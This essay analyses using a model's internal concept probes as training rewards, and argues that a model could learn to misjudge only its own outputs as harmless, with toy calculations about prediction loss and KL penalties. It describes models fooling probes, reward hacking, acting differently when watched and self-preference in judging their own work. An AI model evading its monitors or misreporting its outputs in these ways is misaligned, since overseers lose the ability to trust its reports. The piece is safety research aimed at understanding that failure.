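# Self-evaluation as a weak point in the argument that capabilities protect an AI's concepts

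## Rewards taken from a model's own concepts, and why capabilities might protect them

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend. One proposal is to train a language model on a reward taken from the model's own internal concepts. In the simplest version, the model writes an answer, and a small classifier reads the model's internal activity for that answer and scores how strongly it represents harm. The score is used as the reward, and training shifts the model toward answers with lower harm scores. The same method could use honesty or any other concept that researchers can locate inside the model.

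Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested a reward of this kind on Gemma-3-1B, a small open model from Google. The model wrote five replies to each of a set of toxic internet comments, and a classifier scored the replies for toxicity from the model's internal activity. The researchers then trained the model to prefer the lowest-scoring reply to the highest-scoring one. The share of replies that a separate, text-only classifier labelled toxic fell from 23% to 14%, and the internal classifier still worked after training. This was one run of one model, tested on 100 comments, and toxicity is easy to spot in text, so Wehner and Fritz offer the result as a proof of concept. They ultimately want to reduce dishonesty, which is very hard to detect from text.

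### Concepts, readouts and two kinds of training

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. A concept representation is a pattern in these activations that encodes an abstract property, such as harmfulness or honesty. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for a representation of harmfulness in three open chat models. They gave each model harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a direction in the space of activations that points from harmless to harmful.

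They then tested whether the direction affects the model's answers. They gave the model harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and asked whether each could cause harm. The model normally answers no, but when they pushed its activations along the harmfulness direction, it tended to answer yes. When they instead pushed along the direction that governs refusal, the answer tended to stay no. So these models encode something like a judgement of harm separately from refusal.

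A readout is a function that turns a concept representation into a number. The usual choice is a small linear classifier, which researchers call a probe:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. Researchers fit w and b on labelled examples (Wehner and Fritz used 500 of the model's own replies) and then usually keep them fixed. When the model is trained further, h changes. A live readout takes h from the current version of the model in training. A frozen readout runs an earlier copy, which no longer changes, over the same text and takes h from that copy.

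In the toxicity experiment, Wehner and Fritz scored all the replies with the original model before training began, so training could not improve a score by shifting the activations behind it. Their probe stayed accurate, which is encouraging, but less so than if the scores had been read from the model as it trained.

Language models learn most of their concepts from prediction. The prediction loss measures a model's error in guessing the next piece of text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually came next, averaged over a very large amount of text, nearly all of it written by people. In reward training, the model writes the text itself, a scoring procedure scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This is called on-policy training when the outputs come from the current model at every step. The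 toxicity experiment was similar but not on-policy, since all its replies came from the model as it was at the start.

### Why take a reward from inside the model

If a reward uses the model's own concept of harm, nobody has to write down what harm is. A list of rules misses cases, and labelled examples teach a model whatever they have in common, which may not be harm. But a model that predicts human writing well has already learned a good deal about what people count as harmful, because what people write depends on it.

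*Goals selected from learned knowledge* (Herd, 2024) makes the general case for letting a system first learn all kinds of representations, by whatever method works, and then selecting some of them to serve as its goals. Herd compares the usual approach to teaching an alien about kindness using only examples. The alien might well learn something close but wrong, such as charity with a bad connotation. If you could read the alien's mind, you could wait until it was thinking about kindness and signal "that!".

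Herd also gives a reason to expect the learned concepts to be good. Training on prediction corrects a model on every detail of what came next, so each stretch of text provides a large vector of information, whereas a reward is a single number for the whole output. He offers this as an intuition, and when a reader asked for supporting material, he replied that he had no good reference.

Herd proposed an alternative to reward training in which developers find the representation and edit the weights to tie it directly to whatever part of the system steers its actions. Putting a readout into a reward keeps his reason for trusting learned concepts but brings back reward training. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) makes a practical argument for doing so anyway. Directly editing a network's goals is far beyond current methods, while finding a direction that is active when a model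 cheats is difficult but feasible, so any attempt to shape the internals will probably have to go through training.

Behaviour alone also cannot show whether a model did something for the right reasons, or whether it acted well only because it detected that somebody was watching. Nanda (2026) gives both examples in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He adds that all training optimises some proxy for what people really want, and he sees no principled reason to allow training on outputs but forbid training on internals.

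The readout is a fixed rule applied to activations that training can change. If the average harm score falls during a training run, the answers may have become less harmful, or they may have stayed the same while the activations moved to where the readout gives them a low score. The score alone can't distinguish these cases. As the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky put it in 2022, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The physicist and AI researcher Steven Byrnes quotes this in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) and agrees with it for language models, but he defends a different design that keeps a system's beliefs apart from its desires.

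Evidence supports this worry. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that when a probe's score serves as a penalty in on-policy reward training, a model's representations can shift so that the probe misjudges its outputs. This is a form of representation drift, in which the model's activations for the same text change during training. Researchers measure drift by the difference in a readout's score. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a review of the experiments, reports that drift also occurs in ordinary reward training, with no probe in the reward. The review still favours some training on internals, such as the company Goodfire's use of feature-based rewards, provided that developers hold out from training other measures that do not fail together with the one in the reward.

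### The capability-entanglement argument

The danger depends on how much obscuring a concept would disrupt the model's other thinking, and on how strongly training rewards the behaviour that the concept reveals. Even weak training pressure may be enough if the model can scramble its representation of harm without impairing anything else. If scrambling it would impair much of the model's other thinking, the pressure has to be strong, and the model will usually learn a less disruptive way to earn the reward first.

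According to the capability-entanglement argument, a concept resists distortion because the model's useful abilities depend on it and would be badly damaged if it were distorted. A concept of harm, for example, helps a model predict what a doctor in a novel says on seeing the dose, which clause of a contract the court strikes out, and when a forum thread turns angry. If the model uses one representation of harm for all of these, rather than a separate one for each, then a change that makes it treat a poisonous recipe as wholesome also makes it worse at predicting a coroner's report. The distortion would show up as a higher prediction loss and as worse answers to users who ask about ordinary dangers.

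The other half of the argument, in its strongest form, is that training has a better option than breaking the probe. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, generally finds the easiest way to improve the score. Nanda therefore argues that a probe must be very robust if breaking it is the only way to do well on a task, but that if there is also an acceptable way, the probe only has to be harder to break than the acceptable way is to learn. This is a much weaker requirement. For most requests, a model can lower its harm score by writing a less harmful answer, which it is already able to do.

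*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* illustrates this with a rough calculation in which a model makes 32 attempts at a task and an accurate readout flags 16 of them as cheating. Because the readout is accurate, nearly all of the other 16 passed because the model did not cheat. If one pass in twenty is a mistake, about one of those 16 attempts passed by mistake. Training reinforces what the passing attempts have in common, so at the start it mostly reinforces honest work and only slightly reinforces whatever fooled the readout.

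The calculation holds for a score that enters the reward. It fails if developers differentiate through the readout, which lets the training algorithm compute directly which small change in the activations would lower the score. Rotating one representation slightly is then much easier than changing a complicated behaviour, and the same post predicts that this method will fail. The calculation also leaves out the rest of the reward, and a harm score is seldom the whole reward. If cheating earns more on the task itself, the one attempt that the readout missed also earns that extra reward, so attempts like it may become common faster than its share of the 16 suggests.

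The argument has also been applied to people. Byrnes claimed that the human brain does something like reward training on internal concepts, in that people feel a reward when they believe a friend is happy, even if the friend is far away. A commenter on Byrnes's post asked whether this works simply because the concept is so robust. An accurate model of what others feel is "USEFUL for many other aspects of life", and a person who let it decay to feel better would soon be unable to bargain, or to notice that a colleague was about to resign.

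Two results on language models are consistent with the idea that prediction builds certain concepts early and that models mostly learn to use them in later training. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models until they accepted harmful instructions, and this had minimal impact on the models' internal representation of harmfulness. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw predictor into an assistant. They computed a truthfulness direction from plain true and false statements, for instance about which country a city is in, and found it highly similar in the two versions of a model, although the refusal direction differed. In Llama-3.1-8B, the places where the model stores facts also hardly changed, with correlations of 0.98 or more between the base and the finished model on all seven sets of statements.

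But neither experiment put the concept under direct pressure, because neither rewarded the model for a low harmfulness score or a high truthfulness score. Both models also assessed text written by somebody else, a user's instruction in one case and a researcher's statement about a city in the other.

The argument also requires training to keep penalizing distorted concepts. Prediction training is largely over by the time reward training starts, so the protection then has to come from ordinary text that developers mix back in, a penalty on straying too far from the earlier model, or rewarded tasks that require an accurate concept. Without any of these, a distorted concept may harm the model's users without being penalized in training.

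### An accurate concept that the readout no longer sees

Byrnes replied to the commenter with the best-known gap in the argument, which is that usefulness protects the concept but not the link between the concept and the readout. If the failure that Yudkowsky described were to happen, Byrnes wrote, the accurate model would still be there but would be "invisible to the interpretability technique". The system would still predict coroners' reports as well as ever, because the information about harm would remain somewhere in the activations, but no longer in the part that the readout measures.

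He thinks that this happens to people all the time. His main example is the social behaviour of many smart autistic adults. On his account, innate reactions such as the jolt of eye contact can be overwhelming, so people learn habits of attention that avoid setting them off. He says they still fully understand that the person in front of them is angry, but this understanding no longer triggers the reaction. Whether or not he is right about the psychology, the example illustrates how someone can keep the knowledge that a signal depended on after the signal has stopped.

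The answer seems right as far as it goes, and it limits how much protection we can expect from capability entanglement. But if the model still has the accurate concept, the problem lies in the probe, and developers might be able to replace it with one that finds the concept. Nanda guesses that after training against a frozen probe (one whose weights stay fixed), researchers could probably train another one that works. Wehner and Fritz did fit new probes after their training run, and these ranked a toxic reply above a non-toxic one about 93% of the time.

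### The self-evaluation objection

Another objection is that a concept could still break even if nearly all of the capability-entanglement argument is correct, because a concept can be accurate in one setting and inaccurate in another. Suppose a model reads a stranger's forum post recommending a dangerous dose of a common painkiller, and its representation of harm is strongly active, as it should be. But when the model itself has just written the same advice in answer to a user, the representation is inactive.

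Call any situation in which a model judges an output that it produced a self-evaluation context. A self-only distortion is then a change that makes a concept inaccurate in self-evaluation contexts and leaves it accurate everywhere else. The objection is that rewards taken from a model's own concepts could produce this distortion, and that the model's need for the concept would do little to stop it. It rests on four premises:

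1. Prediction loss rarely covers self-evaluation contexts.
2. The model can tell its own outputs apart from other text and can treat them differently.
3. Reward training acts on exactly those outputs.
4. No other pressure keeps the model's judgement of its own outputs accurate.

The premise about prediction loss removes the protection when a model judges its own writing. Other people wrote almost all of the training text, so the coroner's report and the angry forum thread keep the concept accurate for other people's recipes. Few passages contain next words that depend on a fair verdict about something the model itself wrote, so a wrong verdict there adds almost nothing to the loss.

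The premise whose role is least obvious is that the model can tell its own outputs from other text. If it couldn't, leniency towards its own recipe would extend to everyone's recipes, bringing the full loss of capability that the capability-entanglement argument describes. The distortion therefore needs some internal signal that separates the two kinds of text, though a crude one might be enough.

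Reward training puts pressure on the model's concepts. A readout used in the reward repeatedly scores what the model has just written and hardly ever scores other people's text. This pressure therefore falls almost entirely on how the model evaluates its own writing, which prediction training mostly didn't cover.

The last premise rules out a reply. Models also judge their own output for other purposes, such as finding bugs in programs they have just written. If that work depends on the concept used in the reward, then distorting the concept only for the model's own output would make the model worse at the work. The objection has to hold that this pressure against distortion is absent, too weak, or applies only to other concepts. This is more plausible for harm than for whether a program runs.

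The premises show that training could move in this direction without meeting resistance, not that it will. Writing less harmful answers also improves the score, and Nanda's point about the path of least resistance applies here too. The danger is greatest where the two ways of improving the score affect other rewards differently, for instance where users rate an answer more highly because it includes the dangerous detail. A model that softens the answer then loses some reward, while a model whose concept of harm no longer responds to harm in its own answers keeps the detail and gets both the high rating and the good harm score.

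This affects the calculation with the 32 attempts too, because it assumes a readout that is accurate at the start on the model's own attempts. A probe that researchers fitted and tested on other people's text gives no direct evidence of that. Wehner and Fritz avoided this problem by fitting their probe on the model's own replies, with labels from an outside classifier. But that makes the scheme somewhat less attractive, since an outside source now has to judge the outputs that the concept was meant to judge.

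This objection differs from Byrnes's answer in what is left inside the model. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases a harmful answer gets a good score and the model remains as capable as before.

| | The readout has lost the concept | Self-only distortion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm in a stranger's text | The model encodes it accurately | The model encodes it accurately |
| Harm in the model's own answer | The model encodes it accurately, where the readout does not pick it up | The model encodes it wrongly |
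| A better readout, applied to the model's own answer | Finds the harm | Finds a verdict of harmless |

In the case that Byrnes describes, the model still has an accurate verdict on its own advice about the painkiller, and other parts of the model can use it. If asked whether the dose is safe, the model could answer correctly. After a self-only distortion, the verdict itself is wrong, and everything that depends on it is wrong in the same direction. The model leaves out the warning its answer needed, doesn't refuse when it should, and tells a user who asks that the advice is safe. Yet it judges the same advice unsafe when a user pastes it into a new conversation as a stranger's post.

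The line between the two is not perfectly sharp. A network could encode a lenient verdict on its own answer at one layer and still encode, elsewhere, the facts about doses that imply a correct verdict. A patient reader could presumably infer the harm from those facts, just as a toxicologist could from the text. This still counts as a distortion of the concept because the model no longer puts the facts together in that way when the answer is its own.

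## How much protection prediction loss gives in a rarely seen context

The objection's first premise, that prediction loss rarely covers self-evaluation contexts, is probably true. But prediction loss on other people's text can still give some protection in those contexts if a distortion spreads from one context to the other. A toy model can illustrate how much the protection depends on that spread, though its numbers are arbitrary and don't describe any real training run.

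### A toy model of the trade-off

Suppose reward training lowers the harm score of the model's own answers by d, while the answers stay as harmful as before. If d is 0, the score is still accurate. If the score runs from 0 to 1, d can be at most 1, which would move an answer from the top of the scale to the bottom.

Each unit of distortion earns g in extra reward, so a distortion of d earns g·d. It also makes the model worse at predicting text, which costs

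λκd²(p + ρ²P) / 2

Here p is the share of prediction training in self-evaluation contexts, and P is the share in all other contexts that use the concept, such as coroners' reports. κ measures how much a distorted concept harms prediction where the concept matters, and λ is the weight of prediction loss relative to reward in training. The leakage, ρ, is the fraction of the distortion that spreads to other contexts. If ρ is 0.5 and the model's own recipe scores 0.4 too low for harm, a stranger's equally harmful recipe scores 0.2 too low.

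The penalty grows with the square of the distortion because a very small error barely increases the loss of a model that already predicts well. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive a penalty of the same form for a related problem, the loss of old skills in models that handle both images and text. They measure how far a model's output probabilities have moved from those of an earlier version. This measure has its minimum, zero, when the two versions agree, so its slope there is also zero, and for small changes only a squared term is left. The approximation gets worse as the changes grow, so the toy model is least reliable for near-complete distortion.

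More distortion pays until the next small increase costs as much as it earns. That increase earns g per unit and costs λκd(p + ρ²P) per unit, so the two are equal at

d* = g / [λκ(p + ρ²P)]

Now take g = 0.01, λ = 1 and κ = 10. Let 1% of prediction training apply the concept to other people's text (P = 0.01), and let one part in 100,000 take place in self-evaluation contexts (p = 0.00001). The result depends heavily on the leakage:

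| Leakage ρ | Distortion d* | On a readout from 0 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | about 0.1 | A small error |
| 0.5 | about 0.4 | A large error |
| 0.1 | about 9 | Complete distortion |
| 0 | 100 | Complete distortion |

Self-evaluation is equally rare in every row, so rarity alone does not determine how much protection prediction loss gives. With full leakage, the distortion stays small even though prediction training almost never covers the model's own text. Nearly all the protection is gone when there is no leakage, because complete distortion would then bring a gain of 0.01 and a prediction penalty of only 0.00005. With full leakage, the penalty would be about 0.05, five times the gain.

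With these numbers, distortion becomes complete once leakage falls below about 0.31. This is a fairly demanding threshold for the capability-entanglement argument, because a slight overlap between the two judgements isn't enough. The protection from other people's text is proportional to the square of leakage, so halving leakage cuts that protection to a quarter. The direct coverage p becomes the larger source of protection only when leakage is below about 0.03.

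The thresholds depend on the other numbers. If g were ten times smaller, a leakage of 0.1 would give a distortion of about 0.9 instead of 9. The value of g should count only what distortion gains over a less harmful answer the model could write. Where such an answer does just as well, g is close to zero and distortion isn't worthwhile at any level of leakage. But the ratio between the last row of the table and the first, about a thousand to one, depends only on how much rarer self-evaluation is than other uses of the concept, not on g, λ or κ.

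The toy model also treats leakage as fixed, which probably overstates the protection that prediction loss gives. A network may have many ways to distort a concept, some of which leak more than others. Prediction loss penalizes the leakier ones more, so it may steer training toward the ones that leak least. In that case, it would not prevent the self-only distortion that the objection describes.

### Reward training without a prediction loss

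In many reward stages, λ is zero because prediction training has already ended. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the conventional sequence: pretraining on general text, midtraining on a more selected collection, fine-tuning on demonstrations, and then reward training, with an abrupt change of data between stages. When λ is zero, the denominator in the formula for d* is zero, so the formula sets no limit on the distortion, however much leaks.

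This weakens the capability-entanglement argument, but it doesn't particularly favour a distortion limited to self-evaluation. Without prediction loss, there is also no penalty if the distortion spreads to other evaluations. Some of it probably would spread, and developers could then catch it by testing the model on strangers' recipes.

Developers often use another safeguard, the KL penalty, which charges the model for departing from its earlier output probabilities. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used one to train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human ratings. Leaving out one further term, the reward for an answer y to a prompt x was

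r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here r is the score from a reward model trained on the ratings, π is the current model's probability of giving the answer, and π₀ is the model's probability of giving it before reward training. If training has doubled an answer's probability, the logarithm is about 0.69. With β = 0.02, the value they used, this reduces the reward by about 0.014. The average of the logarithm over the current model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two versions, which is zero only if they give the same probabilities.

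The penalty applies to what the model itself has just written, so it covers the context that prediction loss misses. To add it to the toy model, let μ measure how much a distortion changes the model's word probabilities in its own answers. The same reasoning as before gives an extra cost of βμd²/2, with no small share p in front of it because every training answer counts. If λ is zero,

d* = g / (βμ)

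With β = 0.02 and μ = 10, the same value as κ, the distortion is 0.05, half of what prediction loss allowed with full leakage. So even a weak KL penalty could protect the model's judgement of its own outputs quite well, provided the distortion changes its words. If μ is below 0.5, the distortion is complete again, and if μ is zero, the penalty has no effect.

In the painkiller example, a model that judges its own advice too leniently might leave out a warning that the earlier model would have included. Leaving it out changes the output probabilities, which raises the KL penalty. But if the activations shift in a way that affects only the readout, the output probabilities stay the same and the penalty does not rise. This second case is closer to the failure that Byrnes described. The KL penalty therefore protects better against a false verdict that affects the model's behaviour than against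 a readout that has stopped working.

The penalty can miss even a false verdict, because it covers the model's explicit judgements of its answers only if the training prompts request them. Suppose the model gives the same advice as before, including the warning, but would now answer yes if a user asked whether the advice was safe to follow without the warning. If no prompt in the training run includes such a question, the probability of that yes never enters the penalty.

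The penalty also discourages the honest way of lowering a harm score, which is to write a milder answer, because that changes the model's words. A shift in the activations that leaves the words unchanged incurs no penalty. With a live readout, a stronger penalty therefore puts the honest way at a greater disadvantage. Whether training would find the activation shift depends on how the reward reaches the weights, and a frozen readout would give no reward for it.

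Not all reward training uses a KL penalty. Luo and colleagues point out that two recent methods, DAPO and GSPO, drop it so that models can learn more. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as widely used to preserve abilities, and proposes a compromise that keeps the model close to its earlier probabilities only on answers that a checker has verified as correct. This makes sense for mathematics, but it matters to the objection because the protection then covers only what the checker accepts, and a model most needs to judge its own work accurately when its answer is wrong.

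### Mixing ordinary text back in

Developers can also restore the prediction loss during reward training, which makes λ positive again. Ouyang and colleagues did this because reward training had made their models worse at several standard tests. For every reward-training episode, they added eight examples of text from the original training data, and they multiplied the contribution of this text to each update by 27.8.

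The mix mostly prevented reward training from lowering test scores. On SQuADv2, a reading-comprehension test, the largest model scored 69.8 before any of this training, when given a few worked examples. After reward training, it scored 52.0 without the mix and 69.9 with it. On DROP, which requires some arithmetic on a passage, the three scores were 35.3, 27.8 and 33.3, so the mix prevented only part of the decline.

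Ouyang and colleagues also tried to get the same result with the KL penalty alone, on a smaller model. Even at 2.0, a hundred times its usual strength, the penalty didn't repair the damage, and it greatly reduced the reward. Luo and colleagues offer an explanation for such failures. The penalty limits change on the prompts in the current training run, whereas forgetting comes from change on older tasks. The penalty therefore limits forgetting only if the current prompts are similar to those of the older tasks.

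For self-evaluation this works the other way round. A KL penalty covers the model's own answers and misses much of what it does with other text, while mixed-in text covers other people's writing and misses the model's own answers. InstructGPT had both. In the toy model the two protections add up:

d* = g / [λκ(p + ρ²P) + βμ]

Raising λ from 1 to 27.8 divides the prediction-only distortions in the table by about 28. The units in the toy model are arbitrary, so this is only a loose guide to the effect of heavy mixing. With a leakage of 0.1, the distortion falls from 9 to about 0.33, a real improvement. With no leakage, it falls from 100 to 3.6, which is still complete distortion. The leakage needed to prevent complete distortion falls from about 31% to about 5%.

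Song and colleagues tested mixing again in October 2026, on small models with current methods. They trained a model with 0.76 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems by reward, while up to 5% of the training tokens came from web text, mathematics, code and worked reasoning. Every mixture they tried improved prediction on held-out text of that kind compared with the starting model, whereas reward training in a separate stage made prediction worse. Accuracy in mathematics barely changed, but accuracy in coding fell as the share of mixed-in text rose.

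Another experiment, which used logic puzzles and a model of 124 million parameters, added pretraining text during reward training. The model got better at predicting such text, but its accuracy on the puzzles fell in most comparisons. A developer who cares mainly about the rewarded task therefore has a reason to use little protection of this kind.

When Song and colleagues stopped mixing halfway through the run, the prediction loss rose again, though the better scores on a science test remained. So it seems that mixing has to continue for as long as training on the reward does. They also compared mixing with KL penalties of various strengths, and no penalty matched its combination of good mathematics performance, low prediction loss and retained knowledge. This agrees with what Ouyang and colleagues found four years earlier on much older models.

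These tests measured how well the models predicted held-out text and answered standard test questions. None measured how the models judged their own outputs, so a distortion that affects only those judgments would hardly show in the results. In the toy model with no leakage, complete distortion raises the prediction loss by 0.00005, which a developer watching the loss curve would almost certainly miss.

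### How little on-policy training disturbs

A defender of the capability-entanglement argument might reply that reward training changes models so little that they hardly need the extra protection. The best-known evidence comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and using software tools. Some versions learned from correct answers from other models or a dataset, while others were rewarded for their own correct answers, without any KL penalty. At the same accuracy on the new task, the rewarded models kept nearly all of their earlier performance on unrelated tests, while the others lost a substantial part of it.

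Their explanation is that on-policy training reinforces successful answers that the model already gives with some probability, so it tends to find a solution near the original model. Training on somebody else's answers can pull the model far away. They found that forgetting depends closely on the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task. A simple curve relating the two accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in the language models. They also prove that on-policy training with a pass-or-fail reward ends at the solution nearest the original model among those that always pass, but only under idealised conditions that real neural networks generally don't meet.

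If this is right, reward training has something like a weak KL penalty built in, even when developers don't add one. That helps against distortions that change the model's words, but gives less assurance about its activations. In the image classifier, changes in activations accounted for only about half of the variation in forgetting, so a model can keep its test scores while its activations change a good deal.

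Shenfeld and colleagues also looked at the activations of their language models. They gave the original and the trained models random paragraphs from Wikipedia and compared which paragraphs each model represented as similar. On a scale where 1 means no change, the rewarded models scored 0.94, and the models trained on other answers scored 0.56. The rewarded models' score is encouraging for concepts applied to Wikipedia, but other people wrote Wikipedia, and the objection predicts that a concept will stay accurate on their text.

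In the toy model, a test on other people's text detects the leaked distortion, ρ times d. A small result could mean that d is small, in which case the concept is safe everywhere, or that ρ is small, in which case the concept may be badly wrong for the model's own outputs. The Wikipedia result can't distinguish between these possibilities. The experiments behind it also rewarded correct answers, not a low score on an internal readout, so nothing pushed any particular concept in a particular direction.

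Researchers also disagree about how general the result is. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) likewise attributes reduced forgetting to on-policy data, and gives the KL penalty only a limited role. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports a light reward-training run in which average forgetting was only 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1. The size of a change in a model's outputs also doesn't determine how much earlier performance is lost, since two other training methods in that paper moved the outputs by nearly the same amount, yet one preserved 83% of earlier performance and the other 95%.

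However, *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning* (2026) found no evidence that on-policy data by themselves preserve earlier abilities in models that learn from a stronger teacher model. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, determined how much the models forgot. These models weren't trained with rewards, but the result casts doubt on the explanation. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) found losses in perception and faithfulness among open models after long reward training for reasoning.

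Luo and colleagues used rewards to train models on five tasks in succession. With GSPO, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 70% when tested on each task right after learning it, but only 56% on the same tasks at the end. Its average on eleven outside tests fell from 59.5% to 50.9%. A short run on a single task, like those in *RL's Razor*, probably causes less forgetting than long training on many rewarded tasks.

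For the objection, though, forgetting is the less worrying outcome, because it means that changes spread to other contexts, where ordinary tests can find them. There is evidence that on-policy training hardly disturbs other abilities. This is reassuring about capability, but it also means that training produces fewer of the side effects that would have exposed a distorted concept.

### Whether newer training text covers the model's own outputs

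The value of p in the toy model was a guess, and there are reasons to think it's rising. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of the web pages open to automated collection contained AI-written or AI-edited text, and that the share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025. The share in training data may be lower, since developers filter what they collect. AI text was most common on the least connected sites, at 27.5% of pages, compared with 11.6% on the most central ones.

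Most of this text probably contributes little to p. A passage protects the model's judgement of its own outputs only if the model treats the earlier part as its own and the next words depend on a fair judgement of that part. A page of AI-written advice on roof repair rarely meets either condition. Another model may have written it, nothing marks it as the model's own work, and the page usually ends without anyone saying whether the advice was good.

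Some pages do contain a verdict on a chatbot's answer, such as forum threads where someone posts the answer and others explain what is wrong with it. Such a thread could count as self-evaluation if the chatbot was an earlier version of the model and the model recognises its own writing by style. If the model instead identifies its own writing by its position in the conversation, the thread is only another example of people discussing someone else's text.

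Agent transcripts are more promising. They record an AI system working through a task in many steps, for instance editing a program, running tests and correcting its mistakes. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA used them in midtraining. Pretraining data contain almost no such transcripts, but they made up 10% of the midtraining blend, about 50 billion of 500 billion tokens. The transcripts use the same chat format the model will later use for its own answers, and the model trains only on the assistant's turns. Other models wrote many of the transcripts, but the format presents them as the assistant's own work.

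When an assistant in such a transcript writes that its last edit broke the program, the next words depend on a judgement of its own earlier output. Suppose this is true of one token in a hundred in the transcripts. Then p in the midtraining data would be 0.001, a hundred times the value in the toy model, and the distortion with no leakage would fall from 100 to 1. This is a large improvement but not yet enough, because a distortion of 1 is just at the edge of complete distortion. One in a hundred is a guess, and three features of the data suggest that the true gain is smaller.

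The test results don't count toward the loss. Singhal and colleagues exclude tool responses because training on them made the final models worse, but those responses contain the most reliable evidence of how good the assistant's work is. The assistant's reaction to these results still counts, but a model can predict it mainly by reading that a test failed, without having judged the code correctly beforehand.

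The verdicts are also about whether programs work, and rarely about whether an answer was harmful or dishonest. They may keep a concept of correctness accurate for the model's own code, but the share p differs between concepts and may still be tiny for harm.

Prediction loss rewards agreement with the transcript, even when the transcript is wrong. If the models that wrote the transcripts were too lenient about their own work, a model that learns to predict those transcripts learns the same leniency. Training on more self-evaluation text would then make the distortion worse, and the loss would penalise an accurate judgement.

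Midtraining comes before reward training, so accurate transcripts can give the model a better starting concept. But they don't penalize later distortion of that concept unless developers keep mixing them in during reward training.

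## How a concept could change for the model's own outputs alone

The toy model treated leakage as a number that anyone could set. In a real network, it depends on how the network tells its own text from other text, and on how that information reaches the concept. The simplest case is linear. Suppose one direction in the activations encodes authorship, and let a be a text's component along it, with a = 1 for the model's own answers. Another direction encodes harm. Reward training could then add a small term to one layer's weights that reads a and subtracts a multiple of it from the harm component:

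harm after = harm before − k·a

The model's own answers now score k lower for harmfulness. A text with a = 0 keeps its old score, and a stranger's recipe with a = 0.2 loses 0.2k. Leakage is therefore the strength of the authorship signal on other people's text divided by its strength on the model's own. With the numbers used earlier, even a fairly crude signal allows complete distortion if it is less than about a third as strong on other people's text as on the model's own. A network can learn more complicated rules, such as subtracting only when the answer is harmful, but the linear case is enough to compare the signals a model might use.

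### Position in the conversation

A chat model reads a conversation as one continuous text in which markers show where each turn begins. In reward training, everything the model writes comes after the marker for the assistant's turn. Hardly any ordinary web text does, so position almost perfectly separates the model's own outputs from web text. In the linear case, a would be 1 in the assistant's turn and 0 on a coroner's report, so a change to the concept in the model's own outputs would not affect how the model handles the report.

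Post-trained models process text differently when it appears in the assistant's turn. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured a model's entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words and near zero when it is almost certain of one. They had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, read its own answers to 20 prompts and four other models' answers to the same prompts. Each answer appeared in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn and with no chat formatting. Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three formats, and the assistant's turn lowered it further. In the base model from which Llama was post-trained, entropy was nearly the same on these answers as on the other models' and changed only modestly with the format.

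So after post-training, a model has information about who wrote a text both from its position in the conversation and from the text itself. A distortion that relied only on position would affect any text in the assistant's turn, whoever wrote it. For example, the model would overlook a dangerous dose in a stranger's advice if someone had placed that advice in the assistant's turn. The distinction between position and authorship hardly matters during reward training, because the model itself writes the text in the assistant's turn.

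### Familiar text

A model usually assigns high probability to its own writing, so familiarity could also signal that a text is its own. The standard measure of familiarity is perplexity, the exponential of the model's prediction loss on the text, which is low when each word is close to what the model would have predicted.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used perplexity to explain self-preference bias, the tendency of a judge model to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. They compared models' verdicts on pairs of chatbot answers with those of human voters. Four of the six models whose perplexity they could compute favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and it made little difference whether the judge had written the answers. They couldn't compute perplexity for GPT-4, which had the largest bias of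 the judges they tested.

Later work has found that familiarity is only part of the explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still found self-preference on a coding test among the outputs most familiar to each judge, and it was stronger where the judge recognised the output as its own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), a label naming the author shifted the scores of identical texts, which familiarity can't explain. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, found that Llama-3.1-70B almost never claims to have written memorised text, such as the Declaration of Independence, even though it reads such text with very low entropy.

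If familiarity were the main signal, the capability-entanglement argument would hold up fairly well. Much human writing is highly predictable, including standard contracts, stock recipes and medicine warnings. In the linear case, a would be high on all of it. If the model's concept of harm became more lenient as text became more familiar, the model would misjudge a well-known poison along with its own advice, and prediction loss would penalise the mistake.

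### Recognising its own writing

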